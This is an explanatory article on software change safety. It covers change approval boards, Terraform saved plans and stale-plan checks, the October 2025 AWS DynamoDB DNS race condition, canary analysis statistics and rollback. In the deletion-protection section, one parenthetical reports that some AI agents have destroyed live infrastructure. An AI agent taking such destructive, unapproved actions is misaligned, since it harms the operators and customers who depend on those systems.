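All three boards have the same approval rate and the same failure rate. If *a* is the share of changes approved and *f* is the share of approved changes that fail, a board can have stopped at most (1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* + *af*) of the bad changes. That maximum is 75% at a 90% approval rate and 58% at 95%. The minimum is zero in both cases.

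The boards that rejected nothing are easier to judge, because they prevented no failures by blocking changes. They could still have helped in ways that don't appear as rejections. A board might send a request back for a better rollback plan and approve it the following week, or a team that expects hard questions might fix a weak proposal before submitting it.

The workload makes the charge of rubber-stamping plausible. The firms in the review averaged roughly 50 major changes a week each. A board that handled them all in one two-hour meeting would have less than two and a half minutes per change. Large firms may have several boards, and some major changes may never reach one, but it's hard to see how a committee could examine the technical details at anything like that pace.

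A company could test its own board's judgement by giving the members a set of old change requests, including some that led to failures, with the outcomes hidden. It could then check whether they reject a larger share of the failed changes than of the successful ones. This would take little effort and reveal far more about the board's judgement than the approval rate does.

### Is peer review any better?

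Peer reviewers have an advantage over approval boards because they know the code. DORA warns that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications. Peer reviewers can also look at each change when it is ready instead of a week's worth at once. Yates points out that people review less carefully as the amount of code grows.

However, the surveys offer no better evidence for peer review preventing failures than for boards doing so. Peer review was among the top five predictors of IT performance in 2014, but that performance score left out the change fail rate. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* associates faster code reviews with 50% higher delivery performance, which is also largely about speed. Neither result shows what share of faults reviewers find. The FCA found that firms relied heavily on peer review and manual testing, both of which it called "prone to human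 error".

The outage studies suggest that reviewers are likely to miss the many failures that come from how changed lines interact with everything else, because reviewers see only the changed lines. When an Azure service changed its messages and broke the programs that relied on them, a reviewer could have read every line of the change and found nothing wrong, because the fault appeared in another team's program. The same is true of the login limit and the page that crashed for Portuguese-speaking visitors.

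Reviewers also have a growing volume of code to read. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI tools increase the amount of software teams deliver but often reduce stability.

### What boards are good for

A board can see several teams' plans at once, which a peer reviewer usually can't. Suppose the shop's security team wants to lower the limit on failed login attempts on Monday, and the accounts team plans to make every customer choose a new password the same day. Each change is sensible on its own and would pass peer review, but together they would lock out thousands of people who mistype their new passwords. A board that saw both requests could move one of them to Thursday.

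Approval boards can act as flight control, scheduling changes so that they don't conflict. The FCA mentioned this role with some disappointment, but it is useful. Firms in the FCA's review agreed that the most consistent sign of a risky project was dependence on other projects. The role is also consistent with a high approval rate, since a board can delay a change without rejecting it. A shared calendar, with software that flags overlapping changes, could do some of this without a meeting.

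Boards can also decide who accepts a risk. Releasing software before Christmas with a known weakness is a business decision, and the engineer who wrote the code shouldn't have to make it alone. DORA would keep boards for decisions like this, for coordinating teams and for improving the release process, while peer reviewers and automated checks handle individual changes. Yates suggests letting a change skip the board if a colleague has reviewed it, it has passed its tests, it goes through an automated pipeline and the team has had few recent failures. The board would then have more time for other changes.

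If a change request is only a description in ordinary language, even a careful board's approval does not ensure that the commands the engineer later types will do what the request says. Puppet distinguishes changes written in prose from changes written in code, which a team can test and review in the same form that the machines will run.

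## What does approving a plan before applying it guarantee?

Approving a saved Terraform plan guarantees that Terraform will attempt the actions in the plan and no others. It doesn't guarantee that those actions are harmless or that all of them will finish. The system may also have changed since Terraform computed the plan. AWS doesn't use Terraform to manage the addresses of its database service, but a similar problem there led to an outage of more than fourteen hours in October 2025, after a program applied a badly outdated plan.

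### How Terraform makes and applies a plan

The text files that engineers write for Terraform, a product of the company HashiCorp, are the *desired configuration*. Terraform also keeps a record of everything it has built, called the *state*. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* and *Apply Terraform configuration* describe how a change goes from one to the other:

1. An engineer edits the desired configuration.
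2. Terraform *refreshes* its record by asking the cloud for the current settings of every object in it.
3. Terraform compares the desired configuration with the refreshed record and computes a list of objects to create, update or destroy.
4. If the engineer asks for a saved plan, Terraform writes the list to a file.
5. Someone reads the plan and approves it.
6. The engineer or the pipeline runs the apply command on the file. Terraform locks its record so that no other run can alter it, carries out the actions, updates the record and releases the lock.

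Terraform neither performs nor checks step 5. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform treats being passed a saved plan as approval and applies it without prompting for confirmation. A company that wants a second person to read the plan has to enforce that in the pipeline around Terraform.

Approving only a preview of a plan doesn't guarantee what Terraform will do. During code review, teams often read a *speculative plan*, which Terraform computes only as a preview. Other people may change the system before Terraform computes the plan it will apply, so HashiCorp advises checking that final plan as well.

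### A one-word edit that destroys a database

Suppose the online shop wants to encrypt the database that holds its customers' logins. An engineer changes one word in the desired configuration, from "false" to "true". The cloud in this invented example can't encrypt an existing database, so the plan looks like this:

```
# example_database.logins must be replaced
-/+ resource "example_database" "logins" {
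      ~ address   = "10.0.4.17" -> (known after apply)
      ~ encrypted = false -> true   # forces replacement
        name      = "logins"
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A reviewer who looked only at the edited file would see a sensible security improvement. In the plan, the symbol `-/+` means Terraform will destroy the database and then create a new one, and "forces replacement" marks the setting responsible. The plan's last line also lists one object to destroy, in a change that should destroy nothing. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* has a real example with the same symbols, in which changing the value of one secret makes Terraform replace an object.

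The reviewer still has to work out what the symbols imply. The plan contains nothing about the two million customer accounts in the database, because Terraform manages the database but not its contents. The new database would be encrypted and empty. The plan would look the same for an unused test database.

### What a saved plan fixes

Terraform controls each cloud through a plug-in called a *provider*. HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*, a design document for people who write providers, sets out what a provider may change after the plan.

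| Part of the plan | Example | What can happen during the apply |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and actions | Replace the login database | Terraform attempts these and no others |
| Known values | encrypted = true | The value stays the same, or the provider must report an error |
| Unknown values | address = (known after apply) | The provider or the cloud can supply any value of the right type |

The address is unknown because the cloud provider assigns it when creating the database, so the reviewer is approving whatever address the provider assigns. Terraform also hides some known values. For example, it prints a password as "(sensitive value)", so a reviewer can see that the password will change but not whether the new one is right.

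Just before acting on each object, Terraform gets a final version of that object's plan from the provider. It stops with an error if a known value has changed or if an approved update has turned into a replacement. By then it may already have altered other objects. Terraform also relies on the provider to report results accurately, and it exempts providers built with Terraform's original development kit from some of these errors.

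### If the system changes after approval

Whenever Terraform's record changes, Terraform saves a new snapshot of it with a higher serial number. A saved plan includes the serial number of the snapshot it started from. *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's user forum, explains that this number must exactly match the latest snapshot's when someone applies the plan. If the numbers differ, Terraform rejects the plan as a *stale plan*, meaning that it was computed from a state of the system that no longer holds.

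If two engineers save plans on Monday and one applies hers on Tuesday, the other's plan becomes unusable. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, discards such plans automatically, according to *Run modes and options*. The test for staleness can also reject a good plan. The forum thread *Showing what has changed on stale plan* points out that removing an entry from Terraform's record makes a plan stale, even if nothing in the real system has changed.

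However, the test compares only records, so it can pass when the real system has changed. In a HashiCorp tutorial, for example, the reader saves a plan to put a file in a storage bucket, deletes the bucket by hand and then applies the plan. Terraform starts the apply, which fails only when the cloud returns an error because the bucket doesn't exist.

That failure does no damage, because nobody can put a file in a missing bucket. But Terraform can destroy a database even if people have started using it. Suppose the login database was empty on Monday, when the reviewer approved its replacement, and another team loaded the customer accounts on Tuesday. Loading data doesn't change Terraform's record, so the serial numbers would still match on Wednesday, and Terraform would destroy the accounts exactly as the approved plan specified.

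Terraform has also had bugs in the test itself. *make remote state initial behavior the same as local state* (yardbirdsax, 2023) fixed one that sometimes let people reuse a plan that had partly succeeded, overwriting the newer record with an old one.

### Drift and half-finished changes

*Drift* is a difference between the real state of a system and the state in the management tool's record. It can begin when an engineer repairs something by hand during an incident. The refresh catches many such differences, but HashiCorp describes it as a "best effort". Some clouds accept a setting but offer no way to read it back, and an old provider may be unable to read a new feature. The refresh also covers only objects already in the record, so a server that someone created by hand won't appear in the plan.

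Reviewers may not see all the drift that Terraform finds. IBM, which owns HashiCorp, says that newer versions report changes made outside Terraform only when they relate to something the plan would modify. Engineers can also skip the refresh to save time, or restrict a plan to a few objects. HashiCorp warns that skipping the refresh can produce an incorrect plan and that routinely restricting plans can leave drift undetected.

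An apply can also stop partway. If an action fails, Terraform records what it has done so far, releases the lock and exits. It doesn't undo the completed actions. *terraform apply fails*, an article from the software vendor Encore, explains that cloud providers don't offer a way to create several objects as one all-or-nothing operation. It adds that destroying the new objects can do more harm than leaving them in place, because other systems may already be using them.

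Terraform would destroy the old login database before creating the new one. If the creation failed, the shop would have no login database. Engineers can configure Terraform to create the replacement first, but that wouldn't copy the accounts, and no rollback could recover them without a backup.

A failed run can also leave the record wrong. HashiCorp describes a support case in which a run deleted and recreated an object but failed before saving the final record, so the object existed but was missing from the record. In versions 1.1.0 and 1.1.1, some runs applied nothing, reported success and emptied the record, according to IBM's *v1.1.0/v1.1.1 Bug*, so the next plan would propose building everything again.

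### Policy checks and deletion protection

Software can review plans too. Terraform can export a saved plan as JSON, which other programs can easily read. Companies then check it with tools such as HashiCorp's Sentinel or the open-source Open Policy Agent. They write their rules as short programs, for example to forbid any plan that deletes a live database, and the pipeline blocks plans that break a rule. A correct rule would catch a database deletion that a human reviewer might miss in a plan covering two hundred objects.

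The rule has to match how Terraform records the change. The exported plan would list replacing the login database as two actions, "delete" and "create", so a rule that blocked only objects whose sole action was "delete" would allow the replacement.

Automated policy tools such as Sentinel check only the plan, not the system, so they miss the same problems a human reviewing the plan would miss. A rule can't test an address that is still unknown, or distinguish a full database from an empty one. If an engineer restricts the plan to a few objects, Sentinel checks only the planned changes to those objects. HashiCorp notes that companies can write a rule against restricted plans.

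*Deletion protection* marks an object as one that nobody should destroy. If an engineer had added Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting to the login database's description, Terraform would have rejected the plan above with an error. But the setting is part of that description. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* warns that removing the whole description from the file also removes the protection, and Terraform will then destroy the database on the next apply.

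Many cloud databases have a separate setting that blocks deletion. The cloud enforces it when a delete request arrives, so it works whether the request comes from an outdated plan, a person, or an AI agent (some agents have destroyed live infrastructure). If the team that loaded the accounts on Tuesday had turned this setting on, Wednesday's apply would have failed without deleting them.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

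The outage of 19 and 20 October affected Amazon's Northern Virginia region and began in DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first has to look up the service's name in DNS, the internet's directory, which returns a numeric address. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, which receive requests and pass them to other machines, so Amazon often has to update the list of addresses.

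AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two kinds of program that update DynamoDB's DNS records. The *DNS Planner* monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan specifying which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. *DNS Enactors* apply the plans through Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors do the same work independently in different parts of the region, so updates continue if one fails.

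An Enactor checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It then worked through a list of DNS names, updating each in turn. This usually took very little time. On the night of 19 October, it went wrong as follows (all times are US Pacific):

1. **Just before 11:48 pm:** One Enactor passed its check and then fell far behind while updating the names.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans. A faster Enactor took one and quickly applied it to every name.
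3. The fast Enactor began a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. Meanwhile, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and wrote its old plan over the newer one. It didn't repeat its check, which would now have failed.
5. **11:48 pm:** The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in force. The main name lost all its addresses, and new connections to DynamoDB through that name failed.
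6. The missing plan also prevented the Enactors from applying any later ones, so people had to repair the records.
7. **12:38 am:** Engineers identified the DNS records as the source of the outage.
8. **1:15 am:** Temporary fixes reconnected some internal services and repaired tools that the engineers needed.
9. **2:25 am:** Engineers finished restoring the records. Customers reconnected by 2:40 am, as their systems discarded the empty answers they had stored.

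Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained the delay in a talk, which Kazuya published as an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Only one Enactor at a time could update a particular name. If the name was locked, an Enactor would wait and try again, and one happened to fail to get the lock several times in a row while newer plans piled up.

Howard also explained why the Enactors got stuck. Whenever they switched to a new plan, they saved a pointer to the previous one so that engineers could roll back quickly. Switching plans and saving the pointer had to succeed together. When no plan was in force, there was nothing to point to. The code couldn't handle that, so every update failed.

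Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) identifies five mechanisms that contributed to the failure: the spare Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback pointer. Amazon had added all five to make the system more reliable. Monitoring also hindered the engineers, who took fifteen minutes to find the one alarm that pointed directly at the cause among the hundreds going off.

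### Why the outage continued until the afternoon

Customers could use DynamoDB again by 2:40 am, but the wider outage lasted until 2:20 pm. Much of the trouble was in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. A management program must check in with each of EC2's physical servers every few minutes to keep a *lease* on it, and a server without a lease can't accept new virtual machines. These check-ins needed DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the night, though virtual machines already running kept working.

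At 2:25 am, the program began renewing the leases. There were so many that renewals timed out before they finished, and the failed attempts went back into the queue. The program was overloaded and making no progress, which AWS calls *congestive collapse*. The engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am, they limited incoming work and began restarting the program's machines to clear the queues, and by 5:28 am the program had leases on all the servers.

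That left a backlog in the system that sends network settings to new virtual machines, and some new machines started without a working connection. Automated health checks on load balancers then alternated between failing and passing, which repeatedly took healthy equipment out of service. Engineers disabled the automatic removal at 9:36 am. The network settings system cleared its backlog an hour later, and EC2 fully recovered at 1:50 pm.

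AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide because every region ran the same software. The addresses already in DNS kept working. Howard sees this as an advantage of separating planning from execution, because when no new plan arrives, the Enactors have nothing to change. The team had a tested fix by 22 October, released it to one region on 24 October, and had it in every region by 28 October.

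AWS also promised several other repairs:

- extra protection against applying incorrect DNS plans
- a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks
- tests of the process that recovers leases
- limits on incoming work that depend on the length of the queue

### Checking again at the moment of action

The fault in the Enactors was a *race condition*, which causes a failure only when separate programs act in a particular order. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) calls it a classic case of a gap between checking and updating. Reading the plans more carefully wouldn't have helped, because nothing in the public accounts suggests that any plan was wrong when the Planner produced it.

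*Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025) recreates the fault from the public summary. A model checker is a program that tries every possible order of events in a simplified system, here one Planner and two Enactors. The checker found a sequence in which the fast Enactor applied plan 4 and deleted plans 1 and 2. The slow Enactor then made plan 3 active, and the fast one resumed its clean-up and deleted plan 3.

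Younas repaired the model by making the vulnerable steps *atomic*, so nothing else can happen between them. The TLA+ model also showed no fault while the Enactor's work was a single atomic step. The fault appeared when the model's author split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Real systems split up such work so that the other Enactors don't have to wait for a slow one to finish.

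A system can attach the check to the write instead of making all the work atomic. In Howard's illustration, the slow Enactor had plan 110 while the others had reached plan 145. The slow Enactor could have made its write conditional on the plan in force being older than plan 110. If the system tests that condition and writes the plan in one step, the write fails whenever a newer plan is in force.

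The clean-up could have a similar condition that allows it to delete a plan only if the plan isn't in force. Either condition would have prevented the empty record. With only the clean-up condition, though, the outdated plan would have stayed in force until an Enactor applied a newer one.

AWS already used this technique for its locks. Each batch of updates began with a test that the Enactor still held the lock, and if the test failed, Route 53 rejected the whole batch. This stopped two Enactors from writing to the same name at once, but they could still write in the wrong order because the batch didn't test the plan's age.

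Terraform holds its lock while a command runs, but not while a saved plan waits for approval. Holding the lock during the wait would stop other Terraform runs from making the plan stale, but colleagues would have to wait for the reviewer before making their own changes through Terraform. The lock still wouldn't stop someone from changing the system through the cloud provider's website.

Plan expiry limits the time in which the system can change between approval and execution. HCP Terraform may discard saved plans that nobody confirms within a few weeks, which is a long time for a busy service. A company could set the limit to an hour instead. The executor would still have to check the plan's age at the moment it applies the plan, because the plan could expire during a delay after an earlier check. A delay like this made the slow Enactor's check out of date before it acted.

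Approval of a design can become outdated too. After the outage, the DynamoDB team built a formal model of the system and found that small code changes had introduced the fault after the original design. They then used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to compare the model with the code that had been running. It found the differences that mattered and some that were only simplifications in the model.

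A version check protects only against changes that alter the version number. Loading customer accounts into a database doesn't raise any serial number in Terraform. If the reviewer approved replacing the database because it was empty, the executor needs to receive that condition with the plan and test it immediately before deleting anything. Terraform lets engineers attach some conditions to objects. If a condition fails after Terraform has created an object, Terraform stops before changing the objects that depend on it.

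## How does a canary release detect a bad change?

A canary release detects a bad change by testing whether the new version performs worse than the old one by more than chance would explain. This works well for faults that affect many requests but poorly for rare ones, because a fault must occur often enough in the canary to be distinguished from chance.

### Choosing the two groups

Engineers need to measure the canary separately from the rest of the service. In an example from Google, a canary receives 5% of a service's traffic and fails 20% of its requests. This raises the error rate of the whole service by only one percentage point, which engineers could mistake for ordinary errors. If they plot each version separately, the fault is obvious. AWS teams set separate alarms on the one box for the same reason.

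The group that keeps the old version is the *control*. Without a control, engineers have to compare the service before and after the change, and a lot else can differ between the two periods. After a Monday release, for instance, they might be comparing a working day with a weekend.

The control should resemble the canary in everything except the change. A machine keeps recent answers in a fast memory called a *cache*, which is empty, or "cold", when the machine starts. A new canary can therefore look slower than machines that have been running for weeks, even if the new version is fine. Kayenta, an open-source analysis tool from Google and Netflix, deals with this by comparing the canary with a *baseline*, a group of new machines that start at the same time but run the old version. *Introducing Kayenta* (Kaul and Phillips) describes a typical setup with three new machines in each group.

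Dividing the traffic at random can hide a fault. Suppose the online shop sends a random 1% of login attempts to a server with the new limit of five wrong passwords an hour, and each server keeps its own count. An office whose staff mistype fifty passwords an hour would send that server one wrong password every two hours on average, so the office would almost never reach the limit. To test the change properly, the team would have to send every attempt from a given address to the same group.

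The groups can also interfere with each other, because they usually share databases and other services. CloudKitchens, which processes restaurant orders, had outages in which a new version changed the format of some data and the old version couldn't read it. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that the canary machines then showed fewer errors than the baseline, so the new version looked better in the comparison even though it was causing the outage. CloudKitchens now also monitors its most important operations across all the services involved. Google recommends checking both groups against fixed limits as well as against each other.

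### How many requests it takes

Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a second and the canary gets 1% of them, or 6,000 requests in ten minutes. The old version fails 0.1% of requests, so a healthy canary should have about 6 errors. If the new version doubles the error rate to 0.2%, the canary should have about 12.

Counts as small as six and twelve errors vary a lot by chance, so the difference between them may not reflect a bad change. The table shows how often a simple rule that stops the release at a set number of errors would lead to the wrong decision. It assumes that errors occur independently and that the team knows the normal error rate exactly.

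| Canary duration | Expected errors, healthy | Expected errors, faulty | Stop at | Healthy versions stopped | Faulty versions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 | 12 | 10 errors | 8% | 24% |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 12 | 12 errors | 2% | 46% |
| 1 hour | 36 | 72 | 50 errors | 2% | Under 1% |

With only ten minutes of data, the team has to accept many false alarms or many misses. An hour of data largely solves the problem.

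In practice the team has to estimate the normal rate from the control, which adds uncertainty. If the canary has 12 errors and an equally large baseline has 6, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives a probability of about 12% that two identical versions would produce a split at least this bad for the canary. The rest of the service would give a much steadier estimate, since it would have nearly 600 errors in the same ten minutes, but its warm caches make it a less fair comparison than a fresh baseline.

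Canary size and duration are partly interchangeable. A canary with 10% of the traffic receives 6,000 requests in one minute, while a 1% canary takes ten minutes. Both give the same evidence about the error rate and expose the same number of requests to the fault. A small, long canary is better at catching slow problems such as memory leaks. It also leaves more time to react to a completely broken version, which would fail 10 requests a second in a 1% canary and 100 in a 10% canary. Google points out that performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, so even a long canary can miss them if it runs overnight.

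The release schedule also limits how long a canary can run. Google advises running one canary at a time, so a team that releases twenty times a day has at most 72 minutes for each.

Detecting rare faults takes far more traffic. If one request in a million triggers a fault, the chance of seeing it at least once in 6,000 requests is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^6,000, or about 0.6%. For a 95% chance, the canary needs about three million requests, which would take three and a half days to arrive. Once the new version reached every machine, the same fault would break about 86 requests a day.

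Even then, the team could easily miss a single failure. The canary would have about 3,000 ordinary errors during those three and a half days, and one more would not visibly change the error rate. To notice it, the team would need to track each type of error separately or set an alarm for any new kind of crash.

These calculations assume that the triggering input arrives at random. If it never reaches the canary, a larger sample won't reveal the bug. For example, the shop's "too many attempts" page crashes only for browsers set to Portuguese. If the canary served a region where nobody used that setting, the team could run it for a year without seeing a crash.

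### From measurements to a verdict

Google's Canary Analysis Service (CAS) evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes every day. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, describe the process:

1. A release tool installs the change on part of the service. It tells CAS which machines are the canary, which are the control and what period to compare.
2. CAS collects the readings for each metric from both groups. It needs at least five minutes of data.
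3. For each metric, a statistical *check* compares the two sets of readings and returns a pass or a fail.
4. If any check fails, the whole evaluation fails.
5. The release tool continues, rolls back or alerts a person.

CAS can also return "none" if it can't get the data. By design, it gives no confidence score, because a score would require every release tool to have its own rule for when to act on it.

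Teams can choose the statistical test for each check. One option is Student's t-test, which divides the difference between the two groups' averages by how much that difference would typically vary by chance. A large result is unlikely if the versions behave alike. A team can also allow a margin, so that the check fails only if there is evidence of an increase of more than, say, 5%. Percentage margins work badly for a metric that is usually close to zero, since a rise from one error to two is an increase of 100%.

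Many teams leave the choice to CAS, which may run dozens of tests. It learns from earlier releases which tests a program normally fails, and ignores those failures. This prevents many false alarms, but if an engineer keeps retrying a harmful release, CAS will eventually treat the harm as normal. When it has no history, CAS uses its most lenient settings.

Kayenta's standard test is the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares every canary reading with every baseline reading and counts how often the canary's is higher. Spinnaker is the release tool that runs Kayenta, and its guide *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends at least 50 readings per metric. Fifty readings from each version make 2,500 pairs. If the versions behave alike, the canary should be higher in about 1,250 pairs, and the count would exceed 1,535 by chance only about one time in forty. The test uses only the order of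 the readings, so one large spike can't decide the result. It also assumes that the readings are independent, but a slow minute often follows another slow minute, so false alarms are more common than the formula implies.

Kayenta then combines the results for all the metrics into a weighted score from 0 to 100. Spinnaker's suggested starting setup is three one-hour runs with two thresholds. If any run scores below 75, the canary fails immediately, and the last run must score at least 95 for the release to continue. Kaul and Phillips add that a team can have Kayenta send middle-range scores to a person.

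A weighted score can hide a serious fault. Suppose ten error metrics together make up half the score, and one of them fails while everything else passes. The error group scores 90, the total is 95, and the release continues. Spinnaker's guidance therefore recommends marking vital metrics as "critical", which reduces the total score to zero if any of them fails.

### False alarms

Adding metrics lets a canary catch more kinds of fault, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team runs 20 independent checks and each has a 5% chance of failing a healthy version, at least one will fail in 64% of healthy releases. To bring that down to 5%, the team would have to set each check to fail only about one healthy version in 400, which would make it miss more real faults. Google recommends choosing perhaps a dozen metrics at most, starting with those that best reflect problems users would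 notice.

Checking the results repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. Engineers want to check continuously because users in the canary group suffer from a fault until someone stops the test (*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, 2020). But if an engineer applies an ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate ten times as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to nearly 20%. At Netflix, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian developed tests that let a team check the canary continuously and stop it as soon as the evidence is strong enough, while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit (*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, 2022).

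False alarms delay good releases, and engineers who see too many stop believing the real ones. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents at Google in which people disregarded a failed canary and released a broken version.

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that every code and configuration change at the company must pass. The paper attributes false alarms to overly tight thresholds, canaries too small for the metric, and faults in other teams' services. Checks also become outdated as the services around them change. Meta built a tool that lets engineers replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data, including known incidents, to see what it would have caught and how often it would have been wrong. The company also improved the default checks, which most teams never change.

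Over a year, Meta's false positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers classified 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the company's own figure was too low by only 0.5%. KL and colleagues don't report what share of bad changes the checks caught across the company. That matters because loosening every threshold would also have reduced false positives, while missing more faults.

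CloudKitchens reduced unnecessary rollbacks by sorting its checks into three levels. A failed "critical" check rolls back the release, a failed "warn" check alerts an engineer, who decides whether to roll back, and the company only records the results of "debug" checks. New checks start at the lower levels and move up if they prove reliable.

### How Amazon and Microsoft order their stages

Amazon's waves are a compromise between safety and speed. Updating one region at a time would carry the least risk of widespread harm, but a change could take weeks to reach everyone. Some teams also restore an old version faster than they install a new one, changing 33% of their machines at a time instead of 5%.

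Microsoft's Azure uses the word "canary" for whole regions. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, give the order of the stages:

| Stage | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Stage | An internal test environment |
| Canary | Separate regions for Microsoft's engineers and invited customers |
| Pilot | The first region with ordinary customers |
| Light region, then heavier region | Regions with little traffic, then more |
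| Half of the region pairs, then the other half | The remaining regions |

Azure pairs many of its regions so that one can take over if the other fails, which is a good reason to update paired regions separately. Microsoft's *Validate service updates to avoid disruption to your production API Management instances* names two canary regions and one pilot region for API Management, all in the United States.

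Microsoft tries to make its canary regions representative. *Advancing safe deployment practices* explains that all code and configuration updates go through defined stages, and that Microsoft runs stress tests and disaster drills and deliberately introduces faults in the canary regions. These exercises expose more faults but make the results harder to interpret. Yan, Hsieh and colleagues found in *Aegis* that the canary regions had more than twice as many releases under way as the production regions. They had to set the alarm threshold about four times higher there, which makes small faults harder to see in the regions where Microsoft would most like to find them.

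The waits between stages can be much shorter than Amazon's. Yan and colleagues describe a major urgent repair that goes to 46 regions in five batches, with six to eight hours between batches. The waits total 24 to 32 hours, whereas an ordinary change at AWS typically takes four or five working days.

### Evidence that canaries catch bad changes

All the published evidence here comes from companies that built or run the systems, and some of it is only their own estimates. Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. Davidovich and Chamley report this estimate in *Canary analysis* but don't say how Waze calculated it. When they wrote, Waze was testing a pipeline in which a person still had to confirm each verdict.

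Davidovič and Beyer say that CAS has "likely prevented hundreds" of outages serious enough to need a postmortem. Nobody can count prevented outages directly, so the team considered ignoring CAS's verdicts on a random subset of changes to see what went wrong. They decided that luck affects the size of an outage too much for the results to be clear, and instead looked for past outages that CAS could have prevented with an extra feature. Google groups that didn't use CAS had noticeably more postmortems, though those groups may have differed in other ways.

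Canaries at CloudKitchens blocked more than 1,100 releases in the third quarter of 2025. The company calls these "bad releases" but doesn't say how many would have harmed customers. The count was 82% higher than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases rose by 28%. The company credits its improved checks, but the count would also have risen if a larger share of releases had been faulty.

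Microsoft has published more detailed results for Gandalf, a system that analyses faults across Azure and works out which release, if any, caused them. This is difficult because Azure had more than 300 releases a day, and about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received more than one on the same day. The results use two standard measures, *precision* (the share of alarms that are real) and *recall* (the share of bad changes that raise an alarm).

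Gandalf looks for faults that began soon after a release and appeared in the same places. It discounts a release if the same fault was occurring beforehand, then decides whether the harm is serious enough to stop the release. A fast analysis covers the hour before and after each release, and a slower one covers 30 days. According to Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps*, the system can also find faults that are too small to notice in any one cluster but add up across many. In one case, Gandalf correctly traced machine crashes to a network update released 24 to 72 hours earlier, even though many other releases were under way.

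Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software on the machines that host customers' programs, with a precision of 92.4%. Li and colleagues also report "100% recall", by which they mean that no bad release caused a high-impact outage. Gandalf could have missed any number of smaller faults without lowering that figure.

For the control plane, the Gandalf paper reports 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall on more than 1,200 regional releases. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, 2 of them false, and missed 2 bad releases, so it caught 37 of 39 bad releases, a recall of about 95%. The 99.8% is close to the share of approved releases that were sound, which would be high even for a poor detector because most releases are fine. If Gandalf had approved every release, about 97% of its approvals would have been correct.

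Microsoft's later system, Aegis, looks for control plane changes that harm other components. This is harder, partly because the control plane provides much less data. Azure had millions of machines but only about 50 public regions, and teams release many control plane components one region at a time. Yan and colleagues tested Aegis on three components between January and March 2022, covering more than 60 versions and 700 deployments. Precision and recall were both around 80%, so Aegis missed about one bad change in five. The missed faults all showed up in a signal the researchers hadn't included in the test. They say recall would have been perfect with all the relevant signals, but a team can't know in advance which signals the next fault will affect.

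| System | Published figure | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Waze's canaries | Could prevent a quarter of incidents | Operator's estimate, no method given |
| Google's CAS | Likely prevented hundreds of outages | Operator's estimate |
| CloudKitchens' canaries | Over 1,100 releases blocked in three months | Operator's count |
| Meta's health checks | False positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7% | Measurement, with a manual check of 500 failures |
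| Gandalf, control plane | 37 of 39 alarms real, 2 bad releases missed | Measurement in normal use |
| Aegis | About 80% precision and recall | Measurement on real releases, using one type of signal |

A release can continue despite a correct alarm. Gandalf once recommended stopping an update to the Azure component that handles requests for virtual machines, because errors had appeared in a different component. The team thought from experience that the errors were unrelated, and the release manager bypassed the recommendation. Gandalf issued the same alert in the pilot region. This time the team investigated, found that its update had caused the errors, and had a fix in place by the time customers in that region reported problems.

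## When does rolling back work?

Rolling back works if the old version can still run, it can read the data the new version wrote, and the change has had no irreversible effects outside the system. Even then, the service may stay down for hours, because an overload caused by the change can continue after the rollback.

### How automated rollback works

To roll back without human approval, a pipeline needs an alarm threshold and a version to return to, but nobody has to find the fault first. The online shop might set the threshold at 1% of login requests failing for three minutes in a row. The version to return to is the *last known good version*, usually the newest one that has already run in production without trouble.

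The payments company Stripe releases new code to one of its core services about 400 times a day. According to its annual letter for 2023 (Stripe, 2024), each change first has to pass about 1.4 million tests. It then goes to a rehearsal environment, where the company checks that it can undo the change safely as well as make it. After that, the change goes to a single live machine, and then to 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of the traffic. Software inspects 55,000 metrics during each release. If it detects an anomaly, it takes the machines with the new code out of service and sends their traffic to machines running an older version.

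Rolling back is fast when the old version has never stopped running. AWS's *re:Invent 2025*, a session on release pipelines, explains that a company has to pay for two complete environments if it keeps both during a release. Replacing the old machines a few at a time is cheaper, but the company then has to set up the old version again to roll back.

Google's teams roll back as soon as they reasonably suspect an error, and investigate afterwards. The alternative is to write a fix while the service is down. Google Cloud warns that engineers make mistakes under that pressure, and says Google has repeatedly seen hurried fixes fail or make things worse. A hurried fix also moves the service further from a version the team knows works.

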